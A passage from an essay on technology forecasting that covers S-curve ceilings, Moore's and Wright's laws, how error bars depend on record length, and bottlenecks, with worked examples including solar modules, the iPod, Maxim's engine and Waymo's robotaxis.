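If neither physics nor nature gives the ceiling, a forecaster might hope to find it in the technology's own record. The usual tool is an S-curve, also called a sigmoid, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens towards a ceiling. In the most common version, the logistic curve, percentage growth falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the technology has reached. At 10% of its ceiling it grows at 90% of its full rate, and at half its ceiling it grows at half its full rate. If performance starts at y₀, the ceiling is L and the full rate is r, performance after t years is

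y = L/(1 + (L/y₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

Suppose performance starts at 1 and r is 0.5 a year, which is growth of about 65% a year while the ceiling is still far away:

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 12 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 16 | 97 | 749 | 2,981 |

At year 4, the technology with the higher ceiling is only about 6% ahead, although its ceiling is ten times as high. A forecaster whose measurements are off by 10% couldn't tell the two apart. By year 12 the difference is obvious, but the technology with the lower ceiling has already made most of the improvement it can.

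How much this matters depends on the question. Performance reaches 50 after 9.2 years with the lower ceiling, 7.9 years with the higher one and 7.8 years with no ceiling. A forecaster who is sure only that the ceiling is at least 100 can therefore estimate fairly well when performance will reach 50, but can't say whether it will ever reach 200, since the ceiling could be as low as 100.

The S shape can also mislead people about young technologies. Early progress on a logistic curve looks slow only because the numbers are small. The percentage rate of improvement is highest at the very beginning and falls from then on, so anyone who expects a young technology's rate to rise sharply soon needs a reason other than the logistic curve.

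A logistic curve starts to bend immediately, so three perfect measurements would be enough to find its ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that a real technology may not follow such a curve. They describe one that grows at a constant percentage rate until it is halfway to its ceiling, and only then begins to slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before the halfway point contain no information about that curve's ceiling. Something similar could happen with a new product if its first buyers are enthusiasts who behave differently from everybody else. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to such data will still get a definite ceiling, but only because the formula requires one.

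### Why fitted ceilings come out too low

Sandberg and colleagues also tested how well a forecaster can estimate the ceiling when growth does follow a logistic curve. They took five measurements from before the halfway point of a curve with a ceiling of 1 and added small random errors. Before fitting the data, they assumed the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they also supplied the true growth rate.

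They reasonably conclude that knowing more about the process behind the curve helps. But 0.88 is worse than it looks, because a forecaster who ignored the measurements and guessed the middle of the allowed range would have been exactly right. On average, the data moved the estimate away from the truth.

The estimates were too low, as early estimates of a ceiling typically are. Fits to early data tend to put the halfway point close to the present, according to Sandberg and colleagues, so they put the ceiling at about twice the current level. At year 4 in the table above, such a fit would give a ceiling of about 14, when the true one is 100 or 1,000. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows sharply from the start. The same caution applies to S-curves fitted to AI's progress.

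Forecasts of real events have gone wrong in this direction too. A July 2020 paper used a logistic model to predict a worldwide total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. World production kept growing. American production did peak in 1970, and Hubbert's forecast for it looked right for almost fifty years, until fracking raised production to new records.

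Theodore Modis, a consultant who had fitted more than 15,000 S-curves by 2007, warns of the same bias in *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field. He writes that every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows. Larger errors in the data make this worse, because they leave the program more freedom. The bias probably arises partly because a measurement that happens to be too low looks like the start of a slowdown, and the program bends the curve to fit it. A measurement that is too high can't have the opposite effect, because a logistic curve never grows faster than an exponential.

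Modis's remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and favour the fit with the highest ceiling, which is usually one that gives recent data more weight. This takes a good deal of judgement and doesn't always raise the ceiling enough. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) reports that a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

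Modis replies that 18% was within the expected error. He and Alain Debecker had fitted S-curves to tens of thousands of simulated data sets to find out how large the errors should be. If the data cover about half of the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%, the estimated ceiling should be within 20% of the true one, with 95% confidence. This is far more encouraging than Sandberg and colleagues' results, but it assumes that growth is logistic. The forecaster also has to know that the data cover half of the curve, which early data can't show.

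Microsoft is a good example of how badly estimates of a ceiling can go wrong. In 2007, Modis thought the company might be about halfway to all the revenue it would ever earn, unless it changed so much that it became, in effect, a different species. In the year to June 2025, its revenue was about $282 billion, more than five times the 2007 figure. Modis could say that the exception applies, because Microsoft had changed a lot by then and made much of its money by renting out computing power. But the ceiling isn't much use for forecasting the company if it holds only until the company finds something else to sell.

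### Do technologies follow S-curves at all?

The idea that technologies improve along an S-curve owes much to the business consultant Richard Foster. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) summarises his 1986 theory. Foster argued that early investment in a technology brings little improvement because researchers are still experimenting and failing. Once they have learned enough, the same money brings much more improvement, until the technology gets close to its physical or architectural limits. If he was right, a disappointing start is normal, which gives the argument from immaturity some support. However, Foster expected improvement to speed up only in technologies that eventually matter, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance which those are.

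Clayton Christensen's 1992 research on disk drives cast doubt on the last part of the S-curve, where progress flattens. He found that progress on a component flattened at particular firms, so the component had not necessarily reached its limit. Rebecca Henderson found in 1995 that progress in optical lithography, which prints circuits onto chips, had flattened only for a while. Gans and colleagues argue that the curve's shape depends largely on when companies stop exploring a technology and start selling what they have. If so, an engineer who sees progress flatten at one company should check its competitors' progress before concluding that the technology is near a limit.

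The marketing researchers Sood and Tellis disputed that technologies improve along S-curves. In their data on 14 technologies, performance mostly moved in steps, with long flat stretches between sudden improvements. They later extended their research to 36 technologies in seven markets, and worked with two statisticians to build a forecasting model called Step And Wait. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) describes the model, which uses a technology's own history and the histories of other technologies to predict how long its performance will stay flat and how large its next improvement will be.

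They tested it with a hindcast, in which a method sees data only up to a past date and the researchers compare its forecasts with what followed. The data covered 25 technologies, including lamps, printers, monitors and batteries, and the models had to forecast the last five years. The table gives the median error of the models that used only past performance, converted from the logarithmic scale of the study:

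| Forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 22% |
| No change at all | 27% |
| Logistic S-curve | 31% |
| Exponential growth | 57% |

Step And Wait was the most accurate model, but the forecast that nothing would change came second, ahead of every S-curve and well ahead of exponential growth. When Sood and colleagues gave the models more information, such as a technology's date of introduction and its number of competitors, Step And Wait's error fell to about 14%, less than half that of any other model. On a second measure, which scales the error to the level of performance, the same information made Step And Wait slightly less accurate, and three other models tied with it.

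I expect a no-change forecast to do well over five years if many technologies wait three to five years between steps, as these did. Over thirty years it would do very badly. The steps arise partly because the researchers measured the best product on sale each year. That figure can change only when a company launches something better, so it would move in steps even if engineers were making steady progress in the laboratory.

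Christopher Magee's group at MIT looks at much longer periods. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) argue that in the long run each technology improves by a roughly constant percentage a year, with random ups and downs, rather than in steps or S-curves. They estimate rates from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for some network software. Progress over a few years can look like an S-curve, but the flattening doesn't last.

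The evidence for constant rates is thinner than the size of the study might suggest. It covers 1,757 technologies, but researchers had measured the performance of only about 30. Singh and colleagues estimated the rest from patents, assuming constant rates. They also define the long-run trend by record-breaking performances. A technology that isn't improving sets no records, so a long standstill, like the rocket belt's last thirty years, may add no data points to the trend.

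Steady improvement can't take a technology past a physical limit either. LEDs improved by about 14% a year in Sood and colleagues' data, which run from 1965 to 2009. At that rate, a bulb that gives 94 lumens per watt would reach the limit of 243 in a little over seven years, so the trend will have to slow down around then, however steady it has been.

### One technology or several?

Much of this disagreement comes from what each researcher counts as one technology. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) studied the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest chips made by Intel and its forerunner Fairchild between 1959 and 2013. Over the whole period, growth looks roughly exponential, with density doubling every 17 months at first and every 33 months from 1973. But they found that six successive S-curves fit the data better. In each,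 density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

They connect most of these waves to new ways of making chips. The third wave began when Intel adopted silicon gates, around the time of its first microprocessors in 1971, and levelled off at about 2,800 transistors per square millimetre. A forecaster who had worked out that ceiling perfectly would still have been wrong about the limit for chips, because by 2013 Intel was fitting about 3,000 times as many transistors into the same area.

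A single manufacturing method can follow an S-curve while chips as a whole improve at a fairly steady rate, although their year-by-year progress comes in steps. The number of waves is less certain than the general pattern, because Burg and Ausubel's search procedure favoured flat stretches.

Foster's curve also differs from those of Magee's group in plotting performance against research effort rather than time. Suppose performance grows by 10% a year while total research effort grows by 20%. The curve is exponential when plotted against time but flattens when plotted against effort, because each doubling of effort raises performance by only about 44%. Both descriptions are correct, but the exponential trend continues only as long as somebody keeps funding the extra research.

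Which unit to use depends on what the forecast is for. Someone forecasting household electricity bills can look at lamps in general and ignore the limits of filaments, but an investor in a company that makes only filaments has to consider those limits. As with the rocket belt, the broader unit usually gives the more hopeful forecast, but that forecast assumes that somebody will find a design to replace the present one. For chips, somebody did so five times in a row, but that is partly why people study chips so closely.

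### Room that nobody uses

A technology close to a physical limit can't improve much. If it is far from the limit, a large improvement is possible, but that doesn't show that anyone will find out how to achieve it or pay for the work.

Gans and colleagues compare two electric-car companies of the late 2000s, Better Place and Tesla, that had the same room for improvement. Both relied on lithium-ion batteries, which were expensive and stored too little energy. Better Place took the batteries more or less as they were and built stations where drivers could swap an empty one for a full one. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013, after investors had put in more than $1 billion. Tesla began with a luxury car whose buyers cared less about the price, and kept working on the batteries. The cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018.

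Gans and colleagues suggest that strategy, not physics, limits how far a technology gets. That seems right for these two companies but too strong as a general rule, since no strategy would have made a filament produce 100 lumens per watt. Even a company willing to pay for the work can choose the wrong technology. General Motors spent more than a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells, according to Sood and colleagues, and did not launch a car with a lithium-ion battery until December 2010, four years after Tesla had shown one.

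## Extrapolating a trend, and what youth adds to it

An argument from immaturity is just trend extrapolation if deleting the claim of immaturity leaves the forecast unchanged. For example, someone might argue that solar power is a young technology, that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and that modules will therefore be much cheaper in ten years. The price trend provides all the support for this forecast, so anyone who wants to dispute it should look at the trend.

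If the deletion does change the forecast, the forecaster should be able to say how. Knowing that a technology is young could change the expected rate of improvement, the chance that the trend breaks, or the width of the error bars. A higher rate or a smaller chance of a break would make the forecast more optimistic. Wider error bars would mean that bad and very good outcomes are both more likely.

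### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" more loosely, for the rule that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(−at)

Wright's law, also called the experience curve, comes from a 1936 study of aeroplane manufacturing. It relates cost to cumulative production, x, which is the number of units that anyone has ever made:

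cost = c × x^(−w)

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate w at 0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling cuts the price by 23%. Their figures imply cuts of about 44% for transistors and only 5% for wind turbines.

Wright's law seems to give young technologies an advantage. Suppose factories make 1,000 units a year and each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by 20%. If they have made only 1,000 units so far, they double the total within a year and the cost falls by 20%. If they have already made 100,000, another year of production cuts the cost by about 0.3%.

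But this advantage depends on output staying level, and a growing industry's output rises. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, then x^(−w) shrinks in proportion to e^(−wgt). This is Moore's law with a equal to w × g. Production then doubles at equal intervals, however many units already exist. For solar modules, g was 0.318, so cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years. With w at 0.38, w × g is 0.121. Lafond and colleagues measured the price trend directly and also got 0.121.

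Production figures rarely let us tell the two laws apart, because cumulative production is a running total that one bad year hardly changes. For Japanese beer, yearly growth in production varied by about 9 percentage points, but growth in cumulative production varied by only 1.6.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts once an industry's growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Solar power would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible assumptions about how much people build.

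The choice between the laws also matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise a new technology. If production causes costs to fall, subsidies make the technology cheaper sooner, but if costs fall with time regardless of production, the government could wait. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal link is not.

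### How well trends have forecast costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran hindcasts of six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law based only on annual production, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short periods. A law combining Moore's and Wright's fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

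A forecaster who uses Wright's law has to forecast production first. Lafond and colleagues removed this handicap in their hindcasts of 51 technologies by using the actual future production. Even then, Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's, and their forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Farmer and Lafond use a version of Moore's law called a random walk with drift. It starts from the latest cost instead of a line through all the past costs:

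log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + a random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and it is negative when costs are falling. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage of materials raises the price this year, every later forecast starts from the higher price.

In most of their hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift from only five yearly changes, which takes six years of prices. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicts. Forecasts improved with longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes that were the most they tested in detail. If trends often changed direction, the older data should have made the forecasts worse. They found some sign that progress more than 11 years ahead was slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

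Farmer and Lafond mainly tested whether the errors were as large as their model predicts, which is different from testing whether they were small. In Sood and colleagues' hindcast, a forecast of no change easily beat exponential growth. The random walk model can explain when that should happen. Both forecasts suffer equally from future shocks. Over τ years, ignoring the drift adds (μτ)² to the expected squared error, while estimating it from m yearly changes adds K²τ²/m, where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. So extrapolation does better on average only if

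m > K²/μ²

Solar module prices fell by 10% a year, with shocks of about 15%, so a forecaster would need three yearly changes before extrapolating the trend was better than assuming no change. Aluminium's price fell by only about 2% a year, with shocks of 8%, so a forecaster would need roughly 15 yearly changes. Unless a young technology is improving fast and steadily, its record may be too short for the trend to be worth using.

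### The thirteen technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement, which left 53. The 13 included several commodities, such as crude oil, corn and cane sugar, but also gas-fired power plants, onshore gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. Some may have been improving slowly. The price of Brazilian ethanol, for example, fell by about 5% a year, but so erratically that the fall could have been due to chance.

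This was a reasonable choice for a study of how improving technologies improve. However, Farmer and Lafond applied the test to each technology's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts treated as unknown. A forecaster at the time couldn't have done that, and would have had both nuclear power and solar modules as candidates for extrapolation. Only solar modules are in the results.

Anyone applying the results to an unproven technology has to estimate separately how likely it is to improve. Suppose there is an even chance that its cost will fall by 10% a year, as solar's did, and an even chance that it won't fall at all. The hindcasts can be used to put error bars on the first case, but not to determine whether its probability should be 50%, 80% or 10%.

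The 13 exclusions can't settle that either. They make up about 20% of the 66, but all 66 had at least eight years of data, and many were old products that had long had buyers. Nagy and colleagues required ten years of both cost and production data. A machine like the rocket belt, of which Bell built only a handful, would never have entered either database. Lafond and colleagues took nearly all their technologies from the same 53, and they warn of a strong sample bias because researchers originally collected much of the data to illustrate experience curves.

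### What a short record does to the error bars

Farmer and Lafond's model also gives the size of the error to expect. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error is

(error ÷ K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is now the standard deviation that the forecaster measures from those same m changes, and the error is on a logarithmic scale. The first τ in the second bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift perfectly. The τ²/m comes from a slight error in the estimated drift, whose effect on the forecast grows every year. The fraction in front accounts for K also being an estimate.

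For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the formula gives 2 × (10 + 20) = 60. The square root is about 7.7, so the typical error is 7.7 times the yearly standard deviation. With twenty yearly changes it is 4.1. The table shows the same multiple for other cases:

| Yearly changes on record | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 8.8 |
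| 20 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

With three yearly changes, the expected squared error is infinite, so the formula needs at least five years of prices. Going from 20 yearly changes to 40 reduces the error much less than going from 5 to 10, because by then most of the error comes from future shocks.

For a technology like solar modules, whose price drifts down 10% a year with shocks of 15%, the central forecast is a price about 63% lower after ten years. If the forecaster has only five yearly price changes to work from, the typical error is a factor of 3.2, which is bigger than the forecast fall. With twenty, it is a factor of about 1.85. By my calculation from the same model, the shorter record raises the chance that the price will be higher in ten years from 5% to about 15%, and the chance that it will fall at least tenfold from 2% to 9%.

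So youth does change this forecast. A short record gives somebody who needs a tenfold fall more reason to hope for one, but it leaves even more room for no fall at all.

All these figures are somewhat too optimistic. In the hindcasts, the squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts, probably because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. That makes the typical error about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 11 yearly standard deviations instead of 7.7.

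Short records are riskier still when progress comes in bursts. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. For each of 29 measures, such as memory speed, they looked for years in which the best products improved by more than about 26%. Of the runs of consecutive years that met this threshold, 78% lasted only one year. A forecaster with five years of data might overestimate future progress if those years include a jump, or underestimate it if they don't.

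The formula depends on the length of the record, not the technology's age. Sorbitol, a sweetener, is not new, but Farmer and Lafond's data include only eight years of its prices, so its error bars are as wide as a new product's would be. Youth widens the error bars because a young technology can't have a long record.

### Does youth change the expected rate?

Benson and Magee found that newer technologies tend to improve faster, so a forecaster could reasonably consider newness when estimating the rate of improvement. How much weight to give newness depends on how good the price record is.

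Suppose we estimate from a technology's newness that it will improve by 25% a year, but estimate 10% from its past prices. Estimates based on newness are typically off by about 14 percentage points in Benson and Magee's data. With shocks of 15% a year, a drift measured from five yearly changes is typically off by 6.7 points. If we weight each estimate by the inverse of its squared error, the one based on newness gets 19% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 12.8% a year. With twenty yearly changes, it gets only 5% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 10.8%.

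Even this probably gives youth too much weight, because of the selection effect in Benson and Magee's data. Still, it shows that youth can justify raising a forecast a little when there isn't much data, and that it adds less as more data comes in.

Old technologies can also begin to improve faster. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of launching things into orbit, finds signs that costs have fallen faster with each doubling since 2010, more than fifty years after the first satellite. A forecaster who expected the cost decline to slow because space launch was an old technology would have been wrong.

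M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether information about a market improves forecasts based on past progress. For 204 measures of component performance, they added twenty indicators, including the number of competing manufacturers and changes in the range of products. The indicators didn't improve forecasts of the next advance. The researchers didn't test age this way, but their result suggests that a plausible reason for faster progress may add nothing to a forecast that already uses the record of past progress.

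### Models against experts

An expert might be able to see that a young technology is about to improve before the trend shows it. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs with those of models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, for the six energy technologies where they could. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the models' central forecasts were also closer to the true cost for five of the six.

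Both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. This is only weak evidence that young technologies beat their trends, because the six were related and the comparison covered at most ten years. Meng and colleagues also think that energy policy and market changes probably caused the unexpected improvement.

Other forecasts were much less accurate. The large models that climate researchers use to plan energy systems assumed that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, according to Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the assumed rate would have reduced costs by 23%, while the actual rate reduced them by about 80%.

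Trend models can't always replace experts, because a new technology may have no trend to extrapolate. But experts seem to forecast costs especially badly for such technologies. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, add that experts are often seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes falling outside the ranges they forecast.

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* recommends asking experts an easier question, which is how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. The forecaster then uses the experience curves of past technologies with similar ratings. In a test on solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83% and 100% of the forecast cost range overlapped with actual costs. Three technologies are a small sample, but the method gives forecasters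 a better reference class than "young technologies" for a technology without a price record.

### Trends that stopped

In 1913 the world air speed record was 127 mph. By 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71 spy plane set the current record for a jet, it was 2,193 mph, an increase of about 4.6% a year for 63 years. If the trend had continued, the record would have been about 5,400 mph in 1996 and about 21,000 mph by 2026, which is faster than a satellite in low orbit.

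The record has not changed since 1976. Air resistance heats an aircraft roughly in proportion to the square of its speed, so an aeroplane flying at 5,400 mph would face about six times the heating of the SR-71. There was little reason to pay for a solution, because satellites and missiles could do much of what air forces had wanted faster aircraft to do.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) gives a shorter example from when he ran a large laboratory at MIT. He used the iPod, Apple's music player, to show sponsors how quickly technology was changing. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPod that year had 128. Brooks thinks customers stopped asking for more because by 2007 an iPod could hold almost anybody's whole music collection.

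Farmer and Lafond's formula, applied directly to the iPod, would have given error bars of zero, because the storage doubled exactly each time and so the measured standard deviation was zero. A forecaster would have done better to borrow the standard deviation from other technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, costs that fell faster were also more erratic, and their fitted line gives yearly shocks of about 55% for something that doubles every year. With shocks of that size, only four yearly changes of data, and the correction for carry-over between years, the typical error in a ten-year forecast is a factor of roughly 90.

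The actual error was a factor of 1,250, which on a logarithmic scale is only about 1.6 times the typical error. That is large but not extraordinary. The same calculation for aircraft speed in 1996 gives about 2.3 times the typical error. The comparison is rough, because Farmer and Lafond's line describes costs, not speed or storage. But it suggests that the end of the long trend should have surprised a careful forecaster more than the end of the short one. Under the Lindy rule, the short trend also had much worse odds of lasting.

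Neither trend ended because of the technology's age. The iPod was six years old when its trend ended, and the aeroplane was 73. To predict these endings, a forecaster needed to know about heat, rival technologies and the size of people's music collections. Whether a trend continues also depends on how the technology is defined. The price of digital storage kept falling after 2007, even though the iPod's capacity stopped growing.

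Extrapolating a technology's total cost can mislead a forecaster when only some of its parts are getting cheaper. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, make up half of the total and have not fallen in almost three decades of data. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. They expect no such floor for solar power, because the costs of both the modules and everything else have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990.

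### Counting one trend twice

Solar cells and nuclear power stations are about the same age, but people seem more likely to call solar power a developing technology, probably because its price keeps falling. If so, anyone who cites both its youth and its price trend to forecast improvement is using the same evidence twice.

Counting the same evidence twice can make a forecast look much safer than it is. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that a technology will reach some target price, then sees its price falling fast. If that trend is, say, four times as likely for a technology that will reach the target as for one that won't, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. The forecaster then triples the odds because the technology is still young, which makes them 12 to 1, or about 92%. If "young" only meant that the price was still falling fast, the forecast should have stayed at 80%.

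People can make the same mistake with better data. Wright's law already accounts for low cumulative production, so a forecaster who uses it shouldn't raise the forecast again on the grounds that few units exist. The estimate of 12.8% a year above already includes the technology's newness, so it needs no further increase for that either.

A forecaster can check for double counting by asking whether someone who had never seen the price chart would still call the technology young. A date of invention or a production total would be separate evidence, though possibly weak. If the only reason to call the technology young is that its price is still falling, its youth adds no evidence beyond the trend.

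## Bottlenecks: what holds a technology back and whether work removes it

A price trend shows how fast a technology has been improving but not why, so it gives little indication of when the improvement will end. Forecasters can do better if they know the bottleneck. Around 2010, for example, a forecaster could have argued that electric cars would get much cheaper because the battery was the most expensive part, chemists knew several ways to make better ones, and battery prices were already falling. That argument is a far better reason to expect improvement than the technology's youth, and it would be just as good for an old technology.

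An argument of this kind can still fail, so a forecaster should ask four questions about it:

1. Does anyone know which part is holding the technology back?
2. Do known limits allow a remedy?
3. Is work on that part producing gains that somebody has measured?
4. Once that part improves, what will hold the technology back next?

The rocket belt fails at the second question. Engineers knew that fuel weight was the bottleneck, but physics ruled out a remedy. The last question is the easiest to forget. Suppose the battery makes up half the price of a car and becomes 90% cheaper. The car is then 45% cheaper, and the battery makes up only about 9% of its price, so even a free battery would lower the price only a little more.

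### Maxim's engine

The inventor Hiram Maxim spent the early 1890s trying to build a steam-powered aeroplane. As Evans retells it, Maxim wrote that he had everything about flight working except the engine, because he couldn't make a steam engine powerful enough for its weight. Evans describes the petrol engine, which came later, as a missing piece that appeared unpredictably, so Maxim had no roadmap.

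It was partly predictable, though. Petrol cars had been on the road since 1886, but their engines were still too heavy for flight. Steam offered no apparent remedy, but a forecaster who considered how much power any type of engine could deliver per kilogram might have noticed that car makers had their own reasons to work on the problem.

Maxim may also have been wrong about the bottleneck. In 1894 his test machine, which weighed over three tonnes and ran along rails, produced enough lift to break the guard rails that held it down. Its steam engines weighed less per horsepower than the Flyer's petrol engine, which weighed about 180 pounds and delivered about 12 horsepower. Steam engines need water, which would have been a serious problem on a long flight, but Maxim also had no good way to balance or steer the machine in the air.

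Wilbur Wright said in a 1901 lecture that wings and engines were good enough, and that balance and steering were the main problems left. The Wrights worked on those problems first, using gliders, and then flew with a mediocre engine. Their rival Samuel Langley had a petrol engine more than four times as powerful as theirs, but his aircraft crashed into the Potomac twice in the last months of 1903. Someone who believed Maxim's diagnosis would probably have expected Langley to succeed first.

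### Self-driving cars

In 2020 Evans suggested that self-driving cars might be in Maxim's position. Machine learning had shown how to get from cars that didn't work at all to cars that worked pretty well. But the last 10% might take 90% of the effort, and might need a technique that nobody had yet.

The bottleneck was fairly clear, since the cars drove well most of the time and failed in unusual situations. Human drivers showed that physics allows a remedy, but not that machine learning could provide it. Progress was hard to measure. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had to report to California's regulator the average distance its test cars drove between takeovers by a human driver. That distance was about 11,000 miles in 2018 and 13,000 in 2019, so progress seemed to be slowing, but in 2020 it jumped to about 30,000. Companies had a lot of freedom to choose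 where to test and which incidents to count, so this was never a very good measure, but in 2020 outsiders had little else.

Six years later, driverless taxis are an ordinary way to get around in several cities. Waymo gave 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and twice as many by March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Its fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November, based on a safety recall of the whole fleet that Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Baidu (2026) counted 3.2 million fully driverless rides in China and elsewhere in the first quarter of the year.

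Freeways are the next bottleneck, as Waymo's managers expected. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" when the company opened freeways to paying riders in November 2025. The article also says that construction work and police activity can be different on freeways.

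Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026, and the company paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. It changed the software and resumed freeway rides in late July, but in early November three of its cars entered another construction zone, and one tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and Waymo stopped all freeway rides. Federal investigators are also looking into whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and most of the violations came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

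So Waymo's managers could name the next problem a year in advance, but two rounds of work haven't removed it. The collision rate is more encouraging. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record. Remote staff helped the cars about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter. The cars had no rider on board for 47.9% of their miles, and better driving alone won't reduce that share.

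Evans was too pessimistic about city streets, although he said only that the roadmap might have run out. It's less clear whether he was wrong that the cars needed something different. Asplund, in *Booking.com of robotaxi*, credits neural networks that handle the whole driving task with reviving the industry, after companies had spent more than $30 billion and three of the best-known projects had shut down. On that account, a new technique did arrive, but Waymo had already opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, the year Evans wrote.

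Waymo also made the problem easier. Its cars drive only in areas the company has chosen, and staff can give remote advice in situations the cars can't handle. This takes few people. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* reports 70 on duty at any moment for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. A 2020 forecast that defined success as a car that can drive anywhere without help would still not have come true.

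To outsiders, a bottleneck that is slowly easing can look for years like one that will never ease. Insiders can see more, but their forecasts aren't necessarily better. In December 2025, Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In mid-November 2026, a spokesperson put weekly rides at "over half a million", and FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, thought Waymo was very unlikely to reach a million by the end of the year.

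### How one part can set the pace

Why would one difficult part slow down a whole technology? McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, answer this with a simple model. They treat a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost, and draw links between them. A link from the engine to the gearbox means that changing the engine also changes the cost of the gearbox. A component and everything it affects form a cluster. Inventors then repeat four steps:

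1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster of components that it affects, including itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for everything in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if the cluster as a whole gets cheaper, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

The simplest case is a single component whose new cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If its cost is now c, the chance that a new draw is cheaper is also c, and a successful draw halves the cost on average. The average change per attempt is therefore

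dc/dt ≈ −c × c/2 = −c²/2

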